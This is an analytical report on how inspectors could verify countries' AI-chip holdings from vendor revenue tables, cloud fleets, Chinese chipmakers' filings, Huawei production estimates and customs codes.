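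Huang's claim is almost certainly right about where chips go, but wrong about Nvidia's filings, in which the company reported $10.156 billion, or 22% of revenue, as billed to Singapore. Huang also said that the new method, which sorts revenue by customer headquarters, helped shareholders understand where the chips were being shipped, but it doesn't. John Reed Stark, a former lawyer at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), objected that a customer's headquarters cannot by itself show where a chip ended up, according to EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026). Nvidia gives the same warning directly above the table. Stark accepted, however, that Singapore was mainly a billing location and that the rules allow companies to sort revenue by headquarters.

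The new basis is probably better for investors. Shareholders who want to know whose spending Nvidia depends on learn more from the location of an American customer's headquarters than from the location of its purchasing office in Singapore.

When Nvidia dropped its old revenue line for Singapore, it removed information that was useful for tracing chips. The line was a poor measure of chips in Singapore, but its size showed that many orders were billed far from their destination, and an inspector would want to see those orders first. Nvidia's statement that less than 2% of revenue came from goods shipped to Singapore was even more useful. To calculate that figure, Nvidia must have been able to add up sales by ship-to location, but the notes to the new table give no such figure for any country. Nvidia could have published the old table alongside the new one, or added a third by ship-to location.

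Nvidia may soon have to produce something similar. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked for a full accounting of its revenue from Singapore, Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries, and of the chips sold or shipped there. Huang agreed to provide it. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren have separately asked Nvidia to explain the change in writing by December 14.

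For a treaty, Nvidia's motive matters less than its freedom to choose its reporting method. A vendor that can change its method from one quarter to the next can make new figures incomparable with earlier ones just when someone begins to rely on them, even if it means no harm. A reporting rule for chip sales would have to fix the basis in advance and require figures on both the old and new basis whenever it changed.

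### The accounts of Nvidia's Singapore company

Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary files its own accounts, which show a much larger number. The subsidiary recorded revenue of $117.8 billion in the year to January 2026. Of this, $13.6 billion came from another Nvidia company, which leaves about $104.2 billion from outside customers, or 48% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue. The Financial Times reported on the accounts in November 2026, and Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026) reprints a long extract from that report.

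The accounts of Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary measure something different from the old Singapore line in Nvidia's regional revenue, which covered customers that received their invoices in Singapore. The accounts cover the subsidiary's sales to customers anywhere in the world. A server maker in Taiwan that bought from the subsidiary and received the invoice in Taipei would appear in the accounts but not in the line.

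The subsidiary's outside revenue rose by 72% in the year to January 2026, so it must have been about $61 billion the year before. That is more than twice the $23.7 billion that Nvidia's regional table listed for Singapore that year. The Financial Times extract describes the $23.7 billion as revenue that the Singapore office generated, so it could be mistaken for the subsidiary's revenue.

The subsidiary made a profit of $53 million, or about 45 cents for every $1,000 of revenue. Nvidia as a whole earned about $655 before tax on every $1,000. The Financial Times took this as a sign that Nvidia has little scope to benefit from Singapore's low corporate tax rates. That reading doesn't contradict Huang's remark about tax treaties, because he was explaining why technology companies in general put billing and procurement offices there.

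Such a thin margin suggests that the subsidiary buys its chips from other parts of Nvidia and resells them at almost the same price. An inspector who added up the separate accounts of every Nvidia company could therefore count the same chip twice, once when one subsidiary sold it to another and again when an outside customer bought it. Sales within the group have to be subtracted first, as with the $13.6 billion here. Nvidia's consolidated accounts already exclude them.

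For the year to January 2025, "Nvidia's Singapore revenue" could mean any of these:

| What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales by Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary to outside customers anywhere | about $61 billion |
| Sales billed to customers in Singapore | $23.7 billion |
| Sales to companies with headquarters in Singapore | at most $4.4 billion |
| Goods shipped to Singapore, according to Nvidia | less than $2.6 billion |
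| Goods delivered to Singapore, using the government's percentage | less than $1.3 billion |

The largest figure is more than forty times the smallest. The accounts contain no evidence that $61 billion of chips passed through Singapore, and the Financial Times notes that only a small quantity did. The accounts can still help an inspector decide whom to ask, because a company that invoices nearly half of Nvidia's revenue should have records of who ordered the goods and where they were to go.

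### What the figures can bound

An inspector checking a declaration would like an upper or lower limit on the number of chips in the country. Regional revenue provides few such limits, and they are easy to misuse.

Malaysia has never had its own line in Nvidia's table of revenue by billing location. All the countries without one together accounted for $7.9 billion in the year to January 2025. That is an upper limit on the value of invoices sent to Malaysian addresses, but Malaysia could have received more than $7.9 billion of Nvidia products. Some of the $21.1 billion billed to Singapore and shipped elsewhere may have gone there, and so may goods billed to the United States or Taiwan.

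Revenue by customer headquarters is slightly more useful, because it sets an upper limit on what a country's own companies bought directly from Nvidia. In the year to January 2026, companies based outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for $4.3 billion of revenue in total. French companies, for example, cannot have bought more than that directly, which is equivalent to about 195,000 H100s at $22,000 each. They could have bought many more inside servers from Dell or a Taiwanese manufacturer, and foreign cloud companies could also have installed chips in France.

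The same $4.3 billion covers every company in Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf states and Europe. It was slightly lower than in the previous year, although Nvidia's total revenue grew by 65%. Those countries are probably still buying AI chips, but through American and Taiwanese companies.

Shipping figures come closest to what a declaration needs. If Nvidia's statement is accurate, less than $2.6 billion of its products went directly to Singapore in the year to January 2025. The chips installed there could be worth more than those direct shipments, because chips that Nvidia shipped to a factory in Taiwan could have arrived in Singapore later inside finished servers. They could also be worth less, since some of the goods may have left again. A full table by ship-to location would overstate the holdings of countries with large server factories and understate those of the countries that buy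 the servers.

Suppose Singapore declared that it bought 30,000 H100s that year. The shipping figure allows for up to about 100,000 direct deliveries, so it would neither confirm nor contradict the declaration. A declaration of 200,000 would exceed that limit, but it could still be true if the rest had arrived in servers from abroad. To check either declaration, the inspector would need the individual orders with their ship-to addresses, and the server makers' records of where the finished machines went.

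An inspector would have to check that Nvidia and AMD assign revenue to countries in the same way before adding their figures for a country together. Otherwise, server orders from the same purchasing office could count as Singaporean revenue in one company's accounts and American revenue in the other's.

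## Chips that US cloud companies buy at home and install abroad

Suppose Microsoft buys 10,000 accelerators directly from Nvidia for a data center in Dublin. Nvidia's regional table now assigns sales by the location of the customer's headquarters, so an inspector who read it as a list of national holdings would credit the United States with 10,000 chips that are running in Ireland.

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter gives slightly lower figures, about two-thirds and about 60%. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips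 or computing power they rented abroad.

### How Epoch AI divides the chips among owners

Epoch AI starts with its estimates of total sales and then assigns the chips to owners. Through 2025, Google and Amazon kept the chips they designed, so those are easy to assign. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and rarely names them.

Nvidia's executives sometimes say what share of data center revenue comes from large cloud companies. For most of 2025 it was about 50%. Epoch AI takes "large cloud companies" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and assumes the share includes chips they bought through server makers.

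Financial analysts and research firms estimate each company's share of Nvidia's revenue, and they attribute about 19% of the total through 2024 to Microsoft. Data center products made up about 88% of that total, and Microsoft presumably bought little else, so its share of data center revenue would be 19% ÷ 0.88, or a little over 21%.

Epoch AI then compared these shares with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024, which is implausible because Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%.

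The last step adjusts for price. Hyperscalers reportedly pay 5% to 10% less than smaller cloud companies, so they get more chips for the same money. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount, the correction is:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50%, this comes to between 1.03 and 1.06. If Nvidia sold a million chips and Microsoft accounted for 21% of the revenue, Microsoft would have received about 216,000 to 223,000 of them.

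The discount matters much less than the uncertainty in the shares. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that it bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it bought as many as it planned, and Omdia's count may not cover the full year.

Even with perfect ownership figures, an inspector could not tell which country the chips are in. When OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, Epoch AI counts them as Microsoft's, wherever they are. Epoch AI considers location outside the project's scope for now, and notes that building data centers abroad is "fairly common" for US hyperscalers.

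### Nvidia's split by type of customer

In 2026 Nvidia began to publish a breakdown of its data center revenue into two parts. "Hyperscale" covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and the other part covers smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Hyperscale accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

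The category describes a kind of business and not a nationality, so it could include foreign companies. Its membership can also change. In mid-2026 Nvidia moved one company into Hyperscale because its business model had changed, and revised the earlier quarters to match. Comparing them with the figures that Nvidia first published gives the effect of the move:

| Quarter to | Hyperscale, first version | Hyperscale, revised | Difference |
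|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $17.6 billion | $22.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
| July 2025 | $23.9 billion | $24.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| October 2025 | $30.3 billion | $35.1 billion | $4.8 billion |
| January 2026 | $33.8 billion | $42.2 billion | $8.4 billion |
| April 2026 | $37.9 billion | $43.1 billion | $5.2 billion |

For the quarter to January 2026, the revision raised Hyperscale's share of data center revenue from 54% to 68%. Nvidia does not name the company, but if nothing else changed, the last column shows what that company spent, about $18 billion in the four quarters to January 2026. An inspector could look for a buyer whose spending fits this unusual pattern.

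Nvidia's "sovereign AI" category also shows how many foreign purchases are hard to see in the headquarters table. Nvidia uses the term for projects that build up the AI capacity of countries other than the United States. These projects made up about 15% of data center revenue in 2025, and Nvidia said the main customers were based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. If the same percentage applies to the year ending January 2026, the projects bought about $29 billion of hardware. The headquarters table in Nvidia's *Segment Information* lists only $4.3 billion for all companies outside the United States, Taiwan and China, so at least about $25 billion of the projects' purchases would have to be counted under those three places.

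### How much is abroad

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known count by location, based on public information about roughly 500 large systems. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China had 15%. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but Pilz and colleagues think its overall distribution is broadly representative.

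The dataset may still miss many overseas cloud sites. It includes only systems that had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when they began operating. The leader in early 2025 had 200,000 chips, so a new site with 1,500 similar chips would have been too small to include. A cloud company that spreads its chips over many countries to be near its customers could have many such sites.

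Data center capacity figures give a rough lower limit on the share of chips these companies install abroad. CIO Dive reports an estimate by Synergy Research that the United States has 55% of the world's hyperscale data center capacity, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 58% of the world total. Even if those three companies owned every hyperscale data center in the United States, 3 points of their 58 would be abroad, or about 5% of their capacity. The true share must be higher, since Meta and others also have large American sites. But these figures cover all computing, and AI chips may be more concentrated in the United States than ordinary servers are.

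### Microsoft's chips in the United Arab Emirates

Companies seldom publish chip counts for a foreign country. Microsoft did so for the United Arab Emirates, where it needed US export licenses. Microsoft says its earlier licenses allowed it to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there, as a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 it received licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of newer, Blackwell-generation GB300s. Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region* reported that these would go into Microsoft's own data centers in the UAE over the following months.

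The host government gave a larger figure through the Abu Dhabi Media Office, which wrote that Microsoft had secured licenses for the equivalent of "over 80,000 A100-class chips". Microsoft's two figures add up to 81,900, so the larger number appears to combine chips already in the country with chips that Microsoft only had permission to send. The media office also named only A100s, H100s and H200s, although GB300s make up most of the total.

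Both figures are in A100 equivalents, not physical chips. By peak speed, an H100 is worth roughly three A100s and a GB300 roughly eight. The 60,400 could therefore be about 7,500 GB300s. The 21,500 could be as few as about 7,000 chips, if nearly all were H100s and H200s, or as many as 21,500, if nearly all were A100s. An inspector who expected 80,000 serial numbers might find fewer than 30,000 even if every chip had been delivered and none had gone missing.

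A declaration would need to state how many chips there are of each model and separate installed chips from planned ones. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) already divides its count of Nvidia chips into deployed, installing and announced.

### Records that could divide a fleet by country

The cloud companies have much better information than they publish. The most useful record is probably the delivery address on each server order. Nvidia may have shipped the chips to a factory in Taiwan, but the server maker's delivery note should name the destination data center, for example one in Dublin, or at least a warehouse nearby. The note does not show where servers are moved later, so an inspector would also need the cloud company's transfer records.

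Nvidia's sales records cover only part of some fleets. Google's TPUs account for almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, so even a complete list of Nvidia's deliveries to Google would leave out most of Google's computing power. The inspector would also need delivery records for the TPUs.

Transfers within a corporate group also create records. A US parent company might buy servers centrally and then sell or lease them to the Irish subsidiary that runs the data center. Tax authorities in both countries want to know the price, so the companies have good reason to document the transaction. But these records show who legally owns the servers, which can differ from where they are installed. The parent may still own servers in Ireland, and the Irish subsidiary may own servers in Sweden.

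Export licenses name a destination and have an outside authority's approval. They set a maximum but do not show how many chips arrived. They also cover only some destinations. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026, before the US license rule of that November, that customers in most countries faced no US export controls on leading AI chips.

Cloud companies also publish lists of their overseas regions, often with the types of chip that customers can rent in each. These lists can expose an omission, such as when a state declares no H100s but a cloud region there rents them out. The lists don't give quantities, and they leave out chips that the companies use only for themselves.

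An inspector can estimate the number of chips at a site from its power capacity, if the company discloses it. Epoch AI does this for CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI. In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity, or about 1,470 watts for each chip and its share of the supporting equipment. At that rate, an overseas site with 50 megawatts for computing equipment could run about 34,000 H100s. With B300s, which need about 2,260 watts each, it could run only about 22,000. The inspector would have to know the chip model and whether the site was full.

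Customs records are a separate way to estimate each country's share. The cloud company's own records are a fairly independent check on a host state's declaration, but not on the US declaration, which would probably be based on those records.

### What a share abroad does to national totals

Suppose an American cloud company owns a million chips and keeps some of them abroad, divided equally among four host countries. Local companies in each host country own another 50,000. Figures based on headquarters would assign all of the cloud company's million chips to the United States.

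| Share abroad | The company's chips in the US | Overstatement of the company's US chips | The company's chips in each host state | Share of each host's total that is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 | 11% | 25,000 | 33% |
| 20% | 800,000 | 25% | 50,000 | 50% |
| 30% | 700,000 | 43% | 75,000 | 60% |

The error is much more serious for the host states. With only 10% of the fleet abroad, an inspector who assigned chips by company headquarters would miss a third of the chips in each host state. A host could declare none of the American company's 25,000 chips and still match the inspector's estimate.

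The real hyperscalers' 71% share at the end of 2025 was about 14 million H100-equivalents. If the same 10% of that was abroad, it would be 1.4 million, and 30% would be more than 4 million. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated that all Chinese companies together had little more than 1 million, excluding smuggled chips.

### Who should declare the chips

A treaty could make the host state declare the chips in its territory, or make the owner's home state declare them wherever they are. Either rule counts each chip once if every state follows it. The trouble starts when states choose different rules. With 20% of the invented company's fleet abroad, and leaving aside the host states' local chips, the declarations would be:

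| Rule | US declares | Host states declare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state declares by location | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Every state declares by owner | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| US declares by owner, hosts by location | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| US declares by location, hosts by owner | 800,000 | 0 | 800,000 |

Declaring chips by location makes inspection easier, but it misses chips in countries outside the treaty. If one of the four host states did not join, no country would declare the 50,000 American-owned chips there, even though the United States could easily get the number from the company.

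Having each member state declare the chips its companies own, wherever they are installed, would close that gap and fit the sellers' records better. But it would leave out chips in member states that belong to companies from non-member states, and inspectors would still need the host country's permission to see chips installed abroad.

Ownership can also be hard to determine. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center, but Epoch AI attributes all of its chips to xAI for simplicity. A treaty would need a rule for such cases, especially if the investors came from several countries. If a Chinese company rents American-owned chips in Malaysia, counting by location would assign them to Malaysia and counting by owner would assign them to the United States, so neither method would show China's use of them.

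It is probably safest for both states to report. The host would declare every chip in its territory, and the owner's state would list the chips that its companies hold abroad, with the serial number and host country of each. Only the host's declaration would count toward the world total. If the American list contained 50,000 chips in a host state and the host declared 45,000 of them, inspectors would know which 5,000 to ask about.

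Many mismatches would have innocent causes. A server that left California on December 30 and arrived in January could be on both countries' lists or on neither, so the treaty would need a common reporting date and a category for goods in transit. Companies might also object to giving foreign governments a full list of their equipment. If a company hid chips from both governments, the two lists would match, so inspectors would still have to compare them with the sellers' records.

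## What Chinese chip vendors disclose

Foreign vendors' records cannot include chips that a country makes for itself. This gap hardly matters for most countries, which make no AI accelerators, but China makes many. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the Chinese vendors Huawei and Cambricon sold the equivalent of about 745,000 H100s in 2024 and 2025. Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which suggests that even perfect records from Nvidia and AMD would miss more than half of China's computing power.

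The gap is probably growing. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two companies were likely to gain a much larger share of China's AI server market as Nvidia retreated. Analysts expect domestic accelerators to supply 90% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The amounts are still modest worldwide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, counting chips made there.

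To check a Chinese declaration, inspectors would need the records of Chinese vendors, which answer to the Chinese government. Some of these vendors already publish useful figures, but Huawei, the largest, publishes very few.

### Cambricon

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed in Shanghai, gives unit figures in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), whereas Nvidia's accounts do not include them. The report combines all of Cambricon's chips and boards in one line, with 127,673 units produced, 117,436 sold and 857,057 in stock.

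Few of the 857,057 units in stock can be accelerators. Cambricon had almost the same number a year earlier, when it valued its entire inventory, including raw materials, at 1.77 billion yuan. That averages at most about 2,100 yuan per unit, while its main accelerator, the Siyuan 590, sells for nearly 59,000 yuan. Unless Cambricon had written off most of their value, the units in stock are mainly small, cheap edge chips for use outside data centers.

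Epoch AI separates the accelerators from the edge chips in five steps:

1. Unit sales grew by 201.57% in 2025, so Cambricon sold about 38,900 units in 2024.
2. Production grew by 409.84%, so it made about 25,000 units in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that these were all Siyuan 590s and that Cambricon sold them all, since outside analysts had estimated sales of 25,000 to 26,000.
3. The other 13,900 units sold in 2024 were then edge chips. They brought in 6.54 million yuan, or about 470 yuan each.
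4. Edge revenue in 2025 was 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.
5. Subtracting these from the 117,436 units sold leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

Each Siyuan 590 has about a quarter of an H100's computing power, so Cambricon's 2025 sales come to roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents.

The 2025 count depends little on the assumed edge price. Halving that price gives about 103,000 accelerators, and doubling it gives about 113,800. This range is much narrower than Epoch AI can give for most Nvidia chips.

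The 2024 count is less reliable because the production figure also covers edge chips and Cambricon may not have sold everything it made. However, the count is consistent with reported sales to Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance. That customer accounted for 79% of Cambricon's revenue that year, and press reports put ByteDance's purchases at about 20,000 chips, which is 80% of 25,000.

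But the counts also imply that the average price rose by 26% in 2025. Epoch AI suggests this is because ByteDance received a large discount in 2024. A discount would not explain why the cost of packaging and testing each accelerator also rose, by about 22% on the same counts. Those services may have become more expensive, as Hygon, another Chinese designer, reports. Alternatively, the 2024 count may be too high.

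Cambricon made 10,237 more units than it sold in 2025, but its stock grew by only about 5,400. About 4,900 units left stock without being sold. Cambricon may have used them in its own machines, given them away as samples or scrapped them. Any working accelerators among them would belong in a declaration but would not appear in sales records.

Cambricon's sales outside China were only 67,000 yuan, little more than the price of one accelerator, so its first sales are easy to assign to China. The buyers are hard to identify because Cambricon does not name its five largest customers, which provided 88.66% of revenue. The largest spent 1.7 billion yuan, enough for about 29,000 Siyuan 590s at the average price.

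Unit figures will be even more useful for 2026, because Chinese companies raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% within two months, according to the Russian outlet CNews' *China raises AI chip prices by half in two months* (2026). If Siyuan 590s had cost 50% more in 2025, the same revenue would have come from about 73,500 chips instead of 110,200. But Cambricon publishes its unit figures in its annual report, so chips it sold in January 2025 were not counted there until March 2026.

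### Hygon and smaller vendors

Hygon sells ordinary server processors as well as accelerators, and its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) combines them in one revenue line of 14.36 billion yuan, or about $2.1 billion. Accelerators would account for 2.9 billion yuan of this at a 20% share and 8.6 billion yuan at a 60% share. An estimate of how many accelerators Hygon sold could therefore vary threefold depending on the assumed share, even before accounting for uncertainty about their price.

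Hygon discloses its ratio of sales to production, 98.84%, but not unit figures. The number of chips it sold can't be determined from that ratio alone.

Hygon lists its biggest customers as "first" to "fifth", with the amount each spent. Together they accounted for 90.28% of sales. The first, a company related to Hygon, bought products for what Hygon calls a special project. It spent 8.15 billion yuan, more than all of Cambricon's customers combined.

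The customer may be the server maker Sugon. According to the report, Hygon planned to merge with Sugon, described the deal as a related-party transaction, and dropped it in December 2025. If so, many of the chips probably went into servers for other buyers, and inspectors would need Sugon's records too.

Moore Threads and MetaX, two other Chinese chip designers, narrowed their losses in 2025, according to Feng's *Chinese AI chip designer Cambricon reports a $316M net profit in 2025*. Profits and losses are weak evidence of how many chips a company sold, because it can lose less money by selling more chips, charging more or spending less on research.

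Epoch AI's sales database covers only two Chinese vendors, Huawei and Cambricon. It leaves out Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin. Leaving out smaller designers makes little difference to a world total, but it could matter a lot to a Chinese declaration because China's whole share is only about 10%.

### Estimates for Huawei

Huawei, which makes the Ascend accelerators, is not publicly listed, so listing rules do not require it to publish production figures. It does announce its plans, and in September 2026 it presented a schedule of new chips up to 2029 and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

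Outside analysts have to estimate how many chips Huawei makes. Epoch AI compares figures from the research firms SemiAnalysis and Bernstein, the news outlets 36Kr, Bloomberg and the Financial Times, and the US Commerce Department. The figures cover two models, the 910B and the more powerful 910C.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs |
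| Bernstein | 450,000 910Bs | 350,000 of each |
| 36Kr | 400,000 910Bs | |
| Financial Times | 200,000 910Bs | |
| Bloomberg | | 300,000 910Cs |
| US Commerce Department | | 200,000 in total |
| Epoch AI's choice | 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs | 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs |

The highest total for 2025 is four times the lowest. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. For the 910C, Epoch AI relies mainly on SemiAnalysis, whose estimates are more detailed than the others.

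Epoch AI converts its 2025 figures into 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000. That interval is too narrow to cover the disagreement among analysts, since Bernstein's figures come to about 390,000 H100-equivalents and the Commerce Department's to fewer than that.

Revenue alone would not show how many chips a vendor sold, because the count depends on the price per chip. The consultancy Futurum estimates in *Escape Velocity* that Huawei earned $4.73 billion from AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. That would be 473,000 chips at $10,000 each, or about 237,000 at $20,000.

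For 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many chips Huawei could equip with memory. HBM is scarce in China, so Huawei uses different kinds and sources of memory for different chips:

| Chip | Likely memory | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
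| Ascend 950DT | Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Huawei's computing power would be at most 6% of Nvidia's.

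The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, the same as Epoch AI's total. The match only partly confirms that total, because half of Epoch AI's figure, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's own shipping plan. The other half is based on Epoch AI's estimates of HBM supply.

The number of chips with Chinese HBM is especially uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT increases its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, and that Huawei gets 75% of the output. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Either Chinese production is larger than it appears, or the memory comes from somewhere else.

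Some evidence also comes from the data centers where chips are installed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. Adding up similar estimates for many sites would give a minimum for the country's total capacity, but would miss any chips in storage or at unknown locations.

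### The dies Huawei obtained from TSMC

Some of the silicon in Huawei's chips is foreign. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies (the silicon that does the computing) from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix in South Korea. Futurum lists the die's maker as "SMIC/TSMC" (SMIC is China's leading chip manufacturer). US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, but Huawei reportedly obtained about 2.9 million TSMC dies through front companies.

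A 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two. Epoch AI's totals for 2024 and 2025 are 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which would have required 1.9 million dies. The reported TSMC purchases alone exceed this by a million, and SMIC was also making dies. Some dies must have failed during packaging. Others were probably being held until memory was available, and the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would use 860,000 of them.

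TSMC's records could have revealed this stock before Huawei sold any finished chips. A wafer holds about 80 dies of this size, so 2.9 million dies would fill at least 36,000 wafers. TSMC would have had the dates, quantities and die design, but the orders would have been under a front company's name, so a search for Huawei would have missed them.

The design would be more useful than the name, because inspectors with one Ascend chip could compare its die with the designs TSMC had manufactured and find every order that matched. They would still not know how many dies became working accelerators or where those accelerators went. They would also need SMIC's records for the dies made in China.

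### Reasons to publish and reasons to stay silent

Listed companies have good reasons not to invent figures. Cambricon's directors accept legal liability for the accuracy of its annual report, and stock exchanges question companies about their accounts. The Shanghai exchange, for example, queried the 2025 accounts of Intellifusion, a smaller AI chip company whose enterprise revenue had more than doubled to 536 million yuan. Intellifusion's auditor, Tianzhi International, had to answer point by point in its *Reply to the inquiry letter on Intellifusion's 2025 annual report* (2026).

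Investors like growth, so a listed company is more tempted to exaggerate its sales than to hide them. If it exaggerated, inspectors would waste time looking for chips that did not exist. Hidden sales would be a bigger problem for a treaty, but a company that hid them would have to explain the money some other way or leave it out of its reported revenue and look less successful to shareholders.

The rules let companies disclose little, though. Cambricon's and Hygon's annual reports contain the same standard table for production and sales, but Cambricon gives numbers of units and Hygon gives a percentage. Cambricon might try to switch to a percentage too if inspectors began to rely on its numbers.

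US sanctions give vendors a reason to withhold information. Both companies warn investors that being on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, could disrupt their supplies, and naming a supplier might draw US officials' attention to it. Cambricon paid its largest supplier 4.2 billion yuan in 2025, 55% of its purchases, without naming it. State customers may also want their purchases kept secret, especially for military use. Huawei has the same reasons for secrecy, and no stock exchange requires it to disclose more. Publishing its chip schedule helps it win customers, but they do not need to know how many chips it made last year.

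People who estimate Huawei's output can also have a stake in the figures. The Commerce Department, which gave the lowest figure for 2025, runs the export controls meant to limit that output. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's weakness is a reason to keep the controls. These interests don't make low estimates wrong, but they are a reason to seek production records.

### Records that inspectors would need

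Very little of what inspectors would need is public:

| Record | What it would show | What companies publish now |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry output for each chip design | The largest number of chips the dies could make | No figures for individual accelerators |
| Packaging and testing | How many chips were finished | Costs at Cambricon and Hygon, but no counts |
| Memory purchases | How many chips could have been equipped | No purchase figures for individual accelerators |
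| Production, sales and stock by model | A direct count | Cambricon's totals for all products |
| Sales by customer, including state bodies | Whom to ask about the chips | Some amounts, without names |

These records would be most useful together. If a chipmaker received enough dies for a million accelerators but enough memory for only 850,000, it could have finished at most 850,000. If the state declared 700,000, inspectors would ask about the other 150,000, some of which might have failed or never left the factory as finished chips.

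The weakness is that one government has power over the chipmaker, the foundry, the packaging company and, increasingly, the memory maker, and could order all of them to leave the same chips out of their records.

Foreign suppliers' records are harder to alter than Chinese vendors' own. Before US controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, which Epoch AI considers enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Samsung and SK Hynix should have records of the original sales, even if the memory passed through intermediaries. But Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. As Chinese companies replace foreign memory with their own, foreign suppliers' records will cover a smaller share of the accelerators China makes.

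## Following shipments in customs records

When goods cross a border, the trader or a broker files a customs declaration listing the goods' description, value, weight, origin and destination. Statistical offices add up these declarations and publish the totals, which show where goods physically went, unlike Nvidia's revenue tables. Two governments usually record the same shipment, one as an export and the other as an import, so an inspector can compare the two records. The main drawback is that the published totals cover only broad product categories, none of which is specific to AI accelerators.

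### Codes for servers, parts and chips

Nearly every country sorts goods with the Harmonized System, a list of product codes that the World Customs Organization maintains. The first four digits, called the heading, give a general class of goods, and two more digits narrow it down. Countries can add further digits of their own. AI hardware can fall under at least four of the six-digit codes:

| Code | What it covers | AI hardware it can include |
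|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Accelerators not yet mounted on a board |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator boards and cards |
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete servers |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Some servers and cards |

An accelerator's customs code changes as the chip moves through the supply chain. The chip might leave one factory as a processor, leave the next as a computer part, and arrive at a data center inside a computer.

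Customs codes sort goods by form and function, not by computing power. An H100, a weakened H20 and the controller in a washing machine all have the same code. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses 8542.31 as a stand-in for AI chips and 8471.80 for servers. In 2023, world imports were $304 billion under the first code and $35 billion under the second. A million H100s at $30,000 each would have made up only a tenth of the chip total, so most of it must have been ordinary chips. The server total, by contrast, leaves out servers that traders declared under 8471.50.

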